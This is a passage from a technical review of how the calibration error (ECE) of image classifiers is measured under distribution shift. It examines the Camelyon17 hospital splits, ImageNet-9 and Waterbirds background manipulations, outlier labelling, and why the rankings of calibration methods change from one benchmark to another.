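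Such errors affect the calibration results as well as the training, because wrong test labels make justified confidence look too high. Leaving a small tumour out of the outlines distorts the results more per patch, because the network may be rightly confident about every patch inside the tumour and be marked wrong each time. One way to check is to recompute ECE without the patches closest to an outline. If ECE falls sharply, either the labels there are unreliable or the network is overconfident about patches that show very little tumour, and a pathologist would have to re-examine the patches to tell which.

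### Several splits with one name

Researchers have divided the five hospitals in different ways, and an ECE "on Camelyon17" means little without the split.

| Version | Training | Calibration or validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original challenge | All five hospitals | – | All five hospitals |
| Koh and colleagues (WILDS) | Three hospitals | The same 30 slides; a fourth hospital | A fifth hospital |
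| Wald and colleagues | Four hospitals | The same four hospitals | The fifth hospital |
| Vadlamani and colleagues | Other hospitals | Labelled sample from the two test hospitals | Two held-out hospitals together |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hospital 0 | 200 to 2,000 patches from the test mixture | 90% hospital 0, 10% hospital 2 |

Roschewitz and colleagues subdivide the WILDS data further to compare calibration methods. The comparison needs separate sets of in-distribution images for fitting and testing, but WILDS provides only one.

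The third version comes from *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, by Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021). They needed validation patches from several hospitals, so they moved the fourth hospital into the training set. Their patch counts are hard to reconcile with WILDS. They list 335,996 training patches from four hospitals, exactly the number WILDS has from three (302,436 plus 33,560), and 60,000 validation patches from the same four. That makes 395,996 patches, but WILDS has only 370,900 from those hospitals. Either a count is wrong or at least 25,096 patches are in both sets, in which case some of the calibration results come from images the network had trained on.

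*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses the last version to study conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes instead of a single one. For each labelled calibration patch, the method scores how badly the right class fits the network's prediction. It then picks a threshold that about 90% of these scores stay below, and the set for each new patch includes every class whose score is within the threshold. The set will contain the right class at least 90% of the time on average if the calibration and test patches come from the same distribution.

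An average coverage of 90% can hide poor results at the rarer hospital. If the prediction sets contain the right class for 94% of the patches from hospital 0 and 54% of those from hospital 2, the overall figure is still 90%. In the experiment, every method reached 90% overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90% on the patches where the network was unreliable, and temperature scaling did not fix this. Zhou and colleagues estimated reliability from the network's accuracy on each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in a separate labelled sample.

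Their remedy is to train a second model that predicts whether the first one is right. With two classes, this directly gives a new confidence. If the second model gives a "tumour" prediction a 0.7 chance of being right, tumour gets a probability of 0.7 and normal gets 0.3. On Camelyon17, this improved the coverage of unreliable patches while keeping the prediction sets small.

ECE would hide miscalibration at the rarer hospital even more easily. A network that is calibrated at hospital 0 and overconfident by 20 points at hospital 2 would have a pooled ECE of at most 2% on this mixture. The calibration patches also include some from hospital 2, so the method uses data from the new hospital before the test. In WILDS, by contrast, methods are not supposed to use labels from the fifth hospital.

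### Calibration at every training hospital

Wald and colleagues use calibration to find out whether a network relies on features that won't carry over to a new hospital. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital but 95% in another. The features behind that prediction evidently relate to illness differently in the two hospitals, so the relationship may differ in a third. If the two hospitals have equal numbers of these patients, 90% are ill in the pooled data, and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated at that probability.

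They therefore require calibration within each training hospital:

E[ Y | f(X) = α, hospital = e ] = α

for every hospital e and every predicted probability α. Here X is the image, f(X) the predicted probability of tumour, and Y is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal.

They prove that this is enough in a simple case, where the features follow normal distributions, the classifier is linear, and the relationship between d of the features and the label changes between hospitals. Except in coincidental arrangements of the hospitals, a classifier that is calibrated at more than 2d training hospitals must give all d unstable features a weight of zero, so it is also calibrated at every new hospital. But with four training hospitals, the theorem covers only one unstable feature, and the stain of a slide surely affects more than one. Wald and colleagues call the theory more of a motivation than a full justification.

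The Camelyon17 experiments test three corrections. The first two use isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function that maps each predicted probability to a new one. The pooled version fits this function to the validation patches from all four hospitals together. The robust version picks the function that minimizes the squared error at whichever hospital has the largest error.

The third, CLOvE, retrains the top of the network with a penalty for miscalibration at each hospital:

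penalty = Σₑ (1/mₑ²) Σᵢⱼ (cᵢ − pᵢ)(cⱼ − pⱼ) k(pᵢ, pⱼ)

For patch i, pᵢ is the confidence and cᵢ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if wrong. The inner sum runs over all pairs of the mₑ patches from hospital e, and the function k gives more weight to pairs with similar confidences. If predictions near a certain confidence are wrong more often than that confidence implies, their errors share a sign and the products add up, but if the network is calibrated there, positive and negative products cancel. Unlike ECE, the penalty uses no bins and changes smoothly with the confidences, so a network can train on it.

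The table gives accuracy at the fifth hospital, averaged over four seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training | No correction | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.7% (14.4) | 71.2% (8.9) | 71.2% (8.6) | 75.8% (4.9) |
| CORAL | 72.4% (4.4) | 76.0% (5.4) | 76.8% (6.5) | 80.0% (3.9) |
| IRM | 70.9% (6.8) | 73.3% (6.6) | 73.4% (6.9) | 74.0% (6.1) |

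Unlike temperature scaling, isotonic regression can change accuracy, because it can move the cut-off between the two classes. If 55% of the validation patches with a predicted tumour probability of 0.3 are tumours, the fitted function maps 0.3 to 0.55, and the network now classifies such patches as tumours.

Accuracy improved in every row, but the evidence is weaker that calibration at each hospital caused the improvement. Only the robust fit treats hospitals separately, yet it was hardly better than the pooled fit. CLOvE did best throughout, but some of its gain may come from extra training, because it also trained a new set of layers on the validation patches, which the uncorrected network did not use. Four seeds are few for a method whose standard deviation is 14.4 points, and all the results come from the same ten slides.

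Wald and colleagues also found that models with lower average ECE at the training hospitals were more accurate at the fifth hospital. On an artificial dataset of coloured digits, where the colour misleads the network at test time, the correlation between ECE and accuracy across 300 trained models was −0.92. They suggest choosing, among models that are accurate enough, the one with the lowest average ECE at the training hospitals. This would be useful on Camelyon17, where accuracy at the fourth hospital is a poor guide to accuracy at the fifth. But the finding doesn't cover calibration at the fifth hospital, and a network could become more accurate there while still being badly overconfident.

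### Augmentation and stain

Han and colleagues report ECE on Camelyon17 for the same training methods as on Food-101. With simple augmentation, ECE was 8.73% for standard training and 13.21% for label smoothing. With stronger augmentation, it fell to 4.60% for standard training but rose to 18.69% for label smoothing. Each change was in the same direction as on Food-101.

On Food-101, the size of the error showed that label smoothing must have made the network underconfident. On a two-class task, the same ECE can come from underconfidence or overconfidence, depending on the accuracy. At 95% accuracy, a network can be overconfident by at most 5 points on average, so an ECE of 18.69% would have to come mostly from underconfidence. At 70% accuracy, the same ECE could come from a mean confidence of about 89%. A reader therefore needs the accuracy, or better a plot of accuracy against confidence,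 to know whether the network trained with label smoothing was underconfident or overconfident.

The difference between 8.73% and 4.60% is also small compared with the variation between seeds and slides. The Food-101 results show the same pattern, which makes it more credible that stronger augmentation helps standard training, but the size of the improvement on Camelyon17 is uncertain.

Augmentation may also weaken this test. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found staining to be the main difference between these hospitals. In that work, stain-specific augmentation closed the accuracy gap between familiar and new hospitals on a similar dataset made from the same slides. If a network trains on slides in many artificial shades, the fifth hospital may no longer be out of distribution. A low ECE there would then reflect ordinary in-distribution calibration, and would be little evidence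 of how the network's confidence responds to a change that the augmentation did not cover, such as a rare type of tumour.

Removing the shift is better for a hospital that wants a working classifier, but it confounds a comparison of calibration methods, because two methods with different colour augmentation face shifts of different sizes. WILDS handles this with two leaderboards. One forbids colour augmentation and requires training from scratch, while the other allows specialised augmentation and pretrained networks. Reporting accuracy alongside ECE also helps. If accuracy at the fifth hospital is close to accuracy on new slides from the training hospitals, little of the shift is left.

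Pretraining can reduce the shift in a less visible way. The other 950 slides of the challenge come from the same five hospitals and have no tumour outlines, but a network can be pretrained on them without labels. The stain of the held-out fifth hospital is then no longer new to the network, much as the "unknown" classes of CIFAR-10 are not new to CLIP. Anyone who tests a pretrained pathology network on Camelyon17 should check whether its pretraining data included these slides.

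### Tumour prevalence

Half of the patches in every part of the WILDS split show tumour. The share is usually far lower in a real lymph node, and many nodes contain no tumour. Koh and colleagues balanced the classes to make plain accuracy a sensible measure, since otherwise a classifier could score very well by always predicting "normal". Balancing also removes any differences in prevalence between the hospitals.

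A network that is perfectly calibrated on balanced patches will be badly calibrated on a whole slide. If it gives a patch a tumour probability of p, and the true share of tumour patches is π, the correct probability is

p′ = pπ / (pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π))

provided that tumour patches and normal patches each look the same as before. With π = 2%, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.155. Of the patches that the network calls tumour with 90% confidence, only about one in six would be tumour. The formula can correct this, but only if someone knows π for the new hospital.

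Vadlamani and colleagues show that it can be hard to estimate π from a network's predictions. They averaged the predictions for the two held-out hospitals and got 0.339, although exactly half the patches show tumour. If the predictions are probabilities, the ECE of the tumour probability must be at least 16 points, because a calibrated network's average prediction equals the true share. If they are yes-or-no answers, the reported accuracies imply that the network detected only a little over half the tumour patches.

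A small labelled sample from the new hospitals can be used to correct the average prediction of 0.339. If the labels in that sample exceed the predictions by 0.16 on average, adding 0.16 gives about 0.50. The correction is only as precise as the sample, and it works best when the network's errors are similar from patch to patch. With 100 labelled patches, a tuned version of this method had 84% of the mean squared error of an estimate from the labels alone. When Vadlamani and colleagues used the same labels to adapt the predictions to the new hospitals before correcting the average, the figure fell to 72%. With larger samples, it fell to between 53% and 58%.

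The labelled patches in this experiment are a random sample from all the slides of both hospitals. A pathologist at a new hospital would more likely outline the tumours on one or two slides, which would provide thousands of labelled patches but far less information about the other slides. The prevalence is 0.500 because the patches were balanced, so the experiment also does not test the method where tumour is rare. With π = 2%, a random sample of 100 patches would contain two tumour patches on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none.

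## ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds: changing the background

ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds mainly change what surrounds the object, whereas a new hospital in Camelyon17 changes the look of the whole image. Both test for spurious correlations, links between a feature and a label that hold in the training data but not everywhere. If most training photographs of gulls show the sea, a network can learn to recognise the sea instead of the gull. Its confidence may then match its accuracy for gulls on the coast but be badly miscalibrated for gulls on lawns.

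### Separating objects from backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 from nine groups of ImageNet classes: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish. They used images with a single annotated bounding box and traced the object's outline with GrabCut, a standard segmentation program. They made seven altered versions of the 450 test images in each group, discarding bad cut-outs by hand. They also built a training set, IN-9L, with about four times as many images and no alterations.

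The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L. Guessing would give 11.1%.

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Same-class background | Unchanged | From an image of the same group | 89.9% |
| Random background | Unchanged | From an image of a random group | 75.6% |
| Next-class background | Unchanged | Always from the next group in a fixed order | 71.2% |
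| Object only | Unchanged | Black | 84.1% |
| Object removed | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8% |
| Box removed, black | Black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0% |
| Box removed, tiled | Covered with strips of background | Unchanged | 43.6% |

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on backgrounds as the gap in accuracy between the same-class and random versions, which is 14.3 points here. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the gap leaves out most of the effect of pasting. Accuracy is 20.7 points lower on the random version than on the original photographs, but 6.4 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the same class.

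The gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on IN-9L and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images from the same classes hardly changed it.

Random backgrounds are also much milder than the worst ones. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background made it predict "insect" for 52% of the non-insect objects. An ECE averaged over random backgrounds can therefore be low even if the network is confidently wrong on a few backgrounds.

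### Calibration on three variants pooled together

Han and colleagues measured calibration on this benchmark, which they call ImageNetBG. Their hard set pools the random-background, object-removed and object-only images. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on IN-9L with the same methods as on Food-101.

| Training | Accuracy, hard set | ECE, hard set | ECE, full test set | ECE, hard set, strong augmentation |
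|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.5% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Label smoothing | 82.6% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Focal loss | 81.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Dual focal loss | 81.3% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Inverse focal loss | 81.1% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| High-loss images dropped | 81.8% | 11.5% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| Dynamic regularization | 82.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

With simple augmentation, dynamic regularization lowered ECE on the hard set to 1.32%, from 6.32% with standard training. It beat dual focal loss by only 0.4 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. With strong augmentation the two methods tied, and the improvement over standard training shrank to 1.6 points.

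Han and colleagues report an average accuracy of 81.5% on the three variants for standard training, almost ten points above the 71.8% in Xiao and colleagues' results. A different mix of images is unlikely to explain the gap. If the full test set contains the original images and the three variants in equal numbers, accuracy on the originals is 4 × 85.79% − 3 × 81.51%, or 98.6%. The same calculation gives 98.3% to 98.7% for all nine methods that Han and colleagues compare, which suggests that the assumption about the mix is right.

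Pretraining is a better explanation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, also trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on IN-9L and tested it on random backgrounds. It was right 76.8% of the time even in its worst class, so its average accuracy was higher than the 75.6% of the network without pretraining. Accuracy on the object-removed images must have risen too, because if it had stayed at 55.8%, the other two variants would have had to average 94.4%.

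The 82% is therefore plausible, but Han and colleagues don't report the variants separately. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when the variants are pooled, as in the full test set of CIFAR-8-2. The network could be underconfident by 12 points on objects alone and overconfident by 12 points with the object removed, and still have an ECE of 1.32%.

The two ECE columns for simple augmentation show that label smoothing made the network underconfident on the original images. A pooled ECE can't exceed the weighted average of the ECEs of its parts, so if the full set has an ECE of 10.0% and the hard set has 9.9%, the original images must have at least 10.4%. The network classifies nearly 99% of those images correctly, so almost all of that error must be underconfidence. Standard training probably makes the network overconfident on the altered images, since focal loss, which restrains confidence,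 improved ECE, and inverse focal loss made it worse.

### The right confidence when the object is gone

The object-removed images keep their original labels, so a photo of a garden with a dog-shaped area blacked out is still labeled "dog". Counting every answer on these images as wrong would reduce the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' ResNet-50 on them from 55.8% to zero. In a pool of three equally sized variants, this choice alone can change ECE by up to 18.6 points, several times the difference between standard training and dynamic regularization.

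Keeping the labels also gives better scores to networks that rely on the background, which is the behavior the benchmark was built to expose. A network that ignored the background and gave each of the nine classes a probability of 1/9 would be calibrated on these images, with a Brier score of 0.89. A network that gave its chosen class 55.8%, was right that often, and split the remaining probability evenly among the other classes would also be calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.66, which is lower and therefore better.

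Relying on the background causes errors when backgrounds are random but helps when the object is removed, so the two effects partly cancel when these variants are pooled. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on ordinary ImageNet-9 images and another on images with random backgrounds, which teach it to ignore the background. The second network was 18 points more accurate on random backgrounds and 12 points more accurate on objects alone, but 16 points less accurate with the object removed. Averaged over the three variants, its advantage was less than 5 points.

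Some of the accuracy on object-removed images is legitimate, because the black silhouette preserves the object's shape. The network trained on random backgrounds got 26.7% of these images right, compared with 15.3% when a black rectangle covered the object, probably because it was recognising outlines. The tiled version, which Han and colleagues leave out, hides the outline and would be a better test of confidence based on the background.

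The appropriate confidence depends on the use. A wildlife camera that photographs an empty pond should not report a bird at 60% confidence. A program that sorts blurry photographs may well need to use the background, and Xiao and colleagues point out that people also rely on it when an object is hard to see. For most purposes it would be clearer to report ECE separately for same-class and random backgrounds, and to treat images without an object as outliers.

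### How Waterbirds is made

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds to control how often each kind of bird appears on each background. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. To make the images, the researchers cut birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset, using outlines drawn by annotators, and pasted them onto scenes from the Places dataset. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

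In training, 95% of the birds of each class appear on the usual background. With 4,795 training images, of which 3,498 are in the largest group and 56 in the smallest, this gives roughly the following counts:

| Class | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Waterbirds on land are rare in the training set, but in the validation and test sets, half of the birds in each class are on land and half are on water.

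A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average weights the groups by their size in the training set, so the failure barely lowers it. Sagawa and colleagues could not have found the problem on the training images either, because the network classified all of them correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land.

### How the pairing distorts confidence

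Because the backgrounds are assigned at random within each class, one can calculate how a network calibrated on the training distribution would go wrong in the test. For a bird on water, the probabilities follow

odds(waterbird, given bird and background) = odds(waterbird, given bird) × 0.95 / 0.05

A water background multiplies the odds that a bird is a waterbird by 19 in the training set, but should leave them unchanged in the test set because both classes appear on water equally often there.

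Suppose a bird's appearance alone makes it a landbird with 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1. On water, the network multiplies the odds of a waterbird, 1 to 4, by 19. It predicts "waterbird" with 83% confidence but is right 20% of the time. On land, it predicts "landbird" with 98.7% confidence and is right 80% of the time. The network is overconfident by 63 points on water and 19 points on land, even though it was perfectly calibrated on data with the training pairing. The effect is much smaller for a bird that is easy to recognise. If its appearance alone gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for "landbird", the network is still about 98% confident in the right answer on water.

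Temperature scaling can't repair the prediction on water, because the correct prediction is "landbird" at 80% and scaling never changes the predicted class.

The official Waterbirds validation set has the same balance of backgrounds as the test set, so a temperature fitted on it is already adjusted to the shift. Sagawa and colleagues warn that validation data would usually be a random part of the skewed training data. The benefit of balanced validation images can be large. When Yang and colleagues kept a trained network's features and retrained only its last layer on validation images, accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group rose from 69.1% to 89.0%, while worst-class accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell from 76.8% to 74.4%. A calibration study that used the Waterbirds validation images would have a similar advantage over a user who has only skewed data.

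### Measuring calibration by group

Suppose a network has a mean confidence of 95% on waterbirds on land but classifies only 60% of them correctly. This group makes up 1.2% of the training distribution, so the 35-point gap adds only about 0.4 points to an ECE weighted by training frequencies. The group makes up about 12% of the test set, assuming waterbirds are as common there as in training, so the same gap can add about 4 points to an ECE weighted by test frequencies. A paper that reports one ECE for Waterbirds should therefore state the weights.

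Computing ECE separately in each of the four groups can make a perfectly calibrated network look miscalibrated, because the groups depend on the true class. Suppose such a network gives 100 ambiguous birds a 70% probability of being waterbirds, and 70 of them are. Its predictions are right for all the waterbirds and wrong for all the landbirds, so it would look underconfident by 30 points on the waterbirds and overconfident by 70 on the landbirds.

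Comparing all birds on their usual background with all birds on the unusual one avoids this, provided that the backgrounds are balanced as they are in the test set. If a network ignores the background, whether a bird is on its usual background is unrelated to the network's prediction and to whether that prediction is right. Such a network, if calibrated overall, is therefore also calibrated in each half. If ECE is much higher on unusual backgrounds, the network's use of the background is a likely cause. One can also compute ECE separately for land and water, a split that doesn't involve the true class. Wald and colleagues set the same condition for hospitals, that a model be calibrated on each one separately.

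Yang and colleagues included ECE in a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, among them Waterbirds and ImageNet-9. They found a clear negative correlation between ECE and accuracy in the worst group. Because lower ECE is better, models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to be better calibrated, although the paper describes the relationship as a trade-off. The result is encouraging, but it concerns ECE over the whole test set, not within groups.

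Choosing a model by its ECE worked badly, however. Yang and colleagues computed several validation scores throughout training and stopped where each was best. On Waterbirds, stopping at the lowest ECE lowered worst-group accuracy by 11.0 points compared with the best possible choice, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered it by 0.8. On ImageNet-9 the losses were 16.9 and 0.7 points. This is probably because a network can have a low ECE before it has learned much. Wald and colleagues advised preferring low ECE only among models that were already accurate enough.

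Training for the worst group can itself cause calibration error. When Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO to minimise the loss in the worst of the four groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9% with ordinary settings, and to 86.0% when they stopped training after one epoch. They prove that, for convex problems, the group DRO solution also minimises the average loss under some reweighting of the groups. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but the result suggests that group DRO's probabilities may be better calibrated for the reweighted data than for the test data.

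If the four groups got equal weight, for instance, waterbirds would make up half of the reweighted data, compared with 23% of the original training set. A predicted waterbird probability of 0.8 would then have to be lowered to about 0.55 to be calibrated on a test set with the original class frequencies. The network could therefore be overconfident about waterbirds even if it didn't rely on backgrounds at all.

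### Pasting and labelling errors

Cut-and-paste images have rough edges and traces of the old background. In ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues also used repeated strips to fill the hole left by the new background's original object. IN-9L contains no such images, so the editing may cause part of any change in the confidence of networks trained on it. In Waterbirds the training images are also composites, so this is less of a concern, though a sliver of sea around a pasted gull could still reveal its class.

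The size of a removed object is also a clue to its class. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black backgrounds, so that it could learn nothing from scenery. When a rectangle or tiled strips covered the object, the network still classified about 23% of the images correctly, twice the rate of guessing. This is probably because a large gap suggests some classes more than others.

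Changing the plain background is a useful control for the object-only images. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise whose mix of coarse and fine detail resembles that of natural images. If a network's confidence in the same object differs greatly across the three backgrounds, its confidence on black is a poor measure of how well it recognises the object.

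Sagawa and colleagues assign the Waterbirds classes by species, so a labelling error would affect every image of a species. Seabirds such as gulls, terns and puffins are waterbirds, as are mallards, grebes and other waterfowl, and everything else is a landbird. Under this rule a kingfisher is a landbird, although it lives by water. It is also easy to mislabel species when sorting them by name, since a text search for "tern" would match "Western Meadowlark".

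Each of the 200 species has about 29 test photographs. If one landbird species were mislabelled as a waterbird, about 14 of its photographs would be among the roughly 670 test images of waterbirds on land. A network that recognised them with full confidence would be marked wrong on all of them, which could add about 2 points to the group's apparent overconfidence. The effect of two or three such species could be larger than the differences between good calibration methods, so species on which a network is almost always confident and wrong are worth checking.

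### Empty scenes as outliers

An empty lake shows neither a waterbird nor a landbird, but it looks like the background of many training images. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) uses the term spurious outliers for such images, which contain familiar surroundings but no object from a known class. Contamination in outlier sets is the reverse case, where a known object appears behind an unknown one. Predicting the class that usually goes with the scene is always wrong for spurious outliers, whereas it can count as correct for ImageNet-9's object-removed images.

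In the training set, about 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, and 98% of the birds on land are landbirds. A network that had learned these frequencies and detected no features of either kind of bird would predict "waterbird" with 85% confidence for an empty lake and "landbird" with 98% confidence for an empty forest. If every prediction on an outlier counts as wrong, the network's calibration error on these scenes equals its confidence.

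The 2021 paper found that detection of both spurious outliers and outliers without the familiar background became much worse as the correlation between background and class increased in training. This is expected for spurious outliers, given how often the background and class appeared together. Detection of the others may have become worse because a network that can rely on the background learns less about what birds look like. Some detection methods worked better than others, lowering the false positive rate on outliers without the familiar background by up to 46.73%.

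These results concern detection, but the same design would work for calibration. One could train several networks, with between 50% and 95% of birds on their usual background, and measure each network's confidence on the same empty scenes. The 50% network is the baseline, and only confidence above its level could be attributed to the background. The baseline confidence may itself be high. With 77% landbirds in the training set, a network that had learned only the class frequencies would classify every empty scene as a landbird with 77% confidence.

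## How the splits differ, and when they rank methods differently

The seven constructions differ in how the test images get their labels, what a model can learn about those images beforehand, and how much of the test set is unfamiliar. Any of these differences can change which of two methods has the lower calibration error.

| Construction | What changes | Who supplies the test label | Does the model see the test outliers or the shift beforehand? | Share of the test set |
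|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-8-2, CIFAR-80-20 | A fifth of the classes get random labels | A random draw from the known classes | Yes, in other images of the same classes | 20% outliers |
| CIFAR-10 with six known classes | Four classes are new | Annotators for the known classes; researchers count the rest as unknown | No, unless pretraining included those classes | 40% outliers |
| External and artificial outliers | Images from another dataset or a program join the test | Nobody; researchers count all answers as wrong or leave these images out of ECE | Usually not; Outlier Exposure trains on other outliers | Free choice; one in six in the Outlier Exposure tests |
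| CIFAR-10-C | Noise, blur, weather, digital damage | Annotators who saw the clean images | No, unless augmentation resembles the corruptions | 100% corrupted images |
| Food-101 | Training photographs have wrong labels and intense colours | Website users, checked by the dataset's makers | The flaws are in the training set | No hard set |
| Camelyon17 | The hospital | Pathologists | No | 100% from a new hospital |
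| ImageNet-9, Waterbirds | The background, or the object disappears | Annotators of the source images | ImageNet-9: no; Waterbirds: 5% of training birds | ImageNet-9: about 75% when three variants join the originals; Waterbirds: 50% |

Only the first three rows contain outliers. For those rows and the ImageNet-9 images without an object, ECE depends on what researchers count as correct. Elsewhere the labels stay valid, so a high ECE more directly reflects a mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

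### Nine training methods on five benchmarks

Han and colleagues trained the same nine methods on five of these benchmarks, so their results show whether a method's rank changes between benchmarks. The table below ranks the methods by ECE, with 1 for the lowest. All ranks are for networks trained with simple crops and flips. They are based on the full test set for CIFAR-8-2, CIFAR-80-20 and ImageNet-9, the checked photographs for Food-101, and the fifth hospital for Camelyon17. The confidence penalty rewards predictions with high entropy. Sample-dependent focal loss varies the strength of focal loss with the network's confidence in each image.

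| Training | CIFAR-8-2 | CIFAR-80-20 | ImageNet-9 | Food-101 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Confidence penalty | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Label smoothing | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Focal loss | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sample-dependent focal loss | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Dual focal loss | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse focal loss | 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| High-loss images dropped | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
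| Dynamic regularization | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Label smoothing ranks third on CIFAR-8-2, first on CIFAR-80-20 and last on the other three. Dual focal loss ranks sixth on CIFAR-8-2 but first on Food-101 and Camelyon17. A researcher who tested only on CIFAR-80-20 would therefore recommend label smoothing, even though it ranks last on Food-101.

A difference of one place in the ranking means little. For instance, the third and fourth methods on Food-101 are about 0.1 points apart, which is less than the variation between runs. But a fall from first place to last is too large to be due to chance.

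Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. With nine methods there are 36 pairs, and

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 36

so 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. For the ranks above, τ is 0.56 between the two CIFAR splits, and between 0.61 and 0.83 among ImageNet-9, Food-101 and Camelyon17. Between a CIFAR split and one of the other three, it lies between −0.06 and 0.22, which is hardly better than shuffling the methods at random.

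Label smoothing causes much of this disagreement. Without it, τ between CIFAR-80-20 and the other three rises to 0.36–0.57, but CIFAR-8-2 still agrees poorly with them, at 0.07–0.29.

Outliers may not fully explain why the benchmarks fall into two groups, because the groups also differ in pretraining. Han and colleagues trained the networks for the CIFAR splits from random weights, but started from ImageNet-pretrained networks for the other three. They also chose each method's settings by validation accuracy, so the strength of label smoothing may not be the same in every column. Training both pretrained and randomly initialized networks with fixed settings on all five benchmarks would separate these explanations.

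Rankings also failed to carry over between datasets in a study without relabelled outliers. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) compared seven calibration methods on models that match medical images with text. It ranked the methods by ECE on one dataset, such as retinal photographs from one source, and again on datasets of the same kind from other sources. Over 30 such comparisons, the mean τ was −0.06. Seventeen values were negative, 13 were positive, and none was significantly above zero.

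The lack of significant results is weak evidence. With only seven methods, two rankings must agree on about 18 of the 21 pairs for the agreement to be significant in a standard two-sided test. The mean near zero is stronger evidence, because rankings that partly carried over would give mostly positive values. However, the 30 comparisons share datasets and methods, so they are not independent. The models also learned from only 16 images per class, which probably makes their ECE, and thus the ranks, less stable than for a network trained on a full dataset.

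### What relabelled outliers reward

Label smoothing's ECE changes fairly little, from about 8% on the CIFAR splits to 13% on Camelyon17. Its rank drops from first to last mainly because the other methods do much worse on CIFAR-80-20.

On CIFAR-80-20, a fifth of the test images have random labels, and networks often misclassify images from the known classes too. If standard training was overconfident throughout, its confidence was about 24 points too high on CIFAR-80-20, compared with 5 points on Food-101. A method that lowered every confidence by 15 points would leave 9 points of overconfidence on CIFAR-80-20 but create 10 points of underconfidence on Food-101. These errors are close to the ECEs that Han and colleagues report for label smoothing, 8.3% and 10.5%. A method can therefore do well on CIFAR-80-20 by lowering its confidence on every image, without recognising any outliers.

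Focal loss has a different problem. It gives extra weight to images whose label has a low probability, which is useful when those are hard images with correct labels, but in CIFAR-8-2 many of them are outliers with false labels. With γ = 2, an outlier whose random label has a probability of 0.125 gets about 300 times as much weight as a cat image whose correct label has a probability of 0.95, so training strongly pushes the network to memorise the outlier's label. Inverse focal loss gives more weight to images whose label has a high probability, and it comes second on CIFAR-8-2.

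The results on the outliers alone fit this explanation. On both CIFAR splits, networks trained with inverse focal loss were less confident on the outliers than those trained with focal loss or dual focal loss. Inverse focal loss still ranks below both on the full CIFAR-80-20 test set, probably because it leaves the network overconfident on the 80 known classes.

Dynamic regularization is the only method that ranks in the top four on every benchmark. This consistency is better evidence for the method than its first place on CIFAR-8-2, where its training target for high-loss images matches the ideal prediction for the outliers. However, its inventors chose the benchmarks, and dual focal loss was better calibrated on Food-101 and Camelyon17.

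### How the share of outliers changes the winner

Changing only the number of outliers can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both models classify 95% of the known-class images correctly, and every prediction on an outlier counts as wrong. Model A has a confidence of 95% on known classes and 70% on outliers. Model B has a confidence of 80% on known classes and 20% on outliers.

Model A is perfectly calibrated on known classes and off by 70 points on outliers. Model B is off by 15 points on known classes and 20 on outliers. The two kinds of image fall into separate confidence bins, so for a share s of outliers

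ECE(A) = 0.70 × s

ECE(B) = 0.15 × (1 − s) + 0.20 × s

The two ECEs are equal at s = 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%. Model A has the lower ECE below that share, and model B has the lower ECE above it. The crossing point would be the same if the outliers had random labels, because both models would then be correct by chance on the same share of outliers.

A third model gives every image a confidence of 76%. It also classifies 95% of known-class images correctly, so when 20% of images are outliers, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95%, or 76%. All its predictions fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero.

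| Share of outliers | Model A | Model B | Always 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| One in six | 11.7% | 15.8% | 3.2% |
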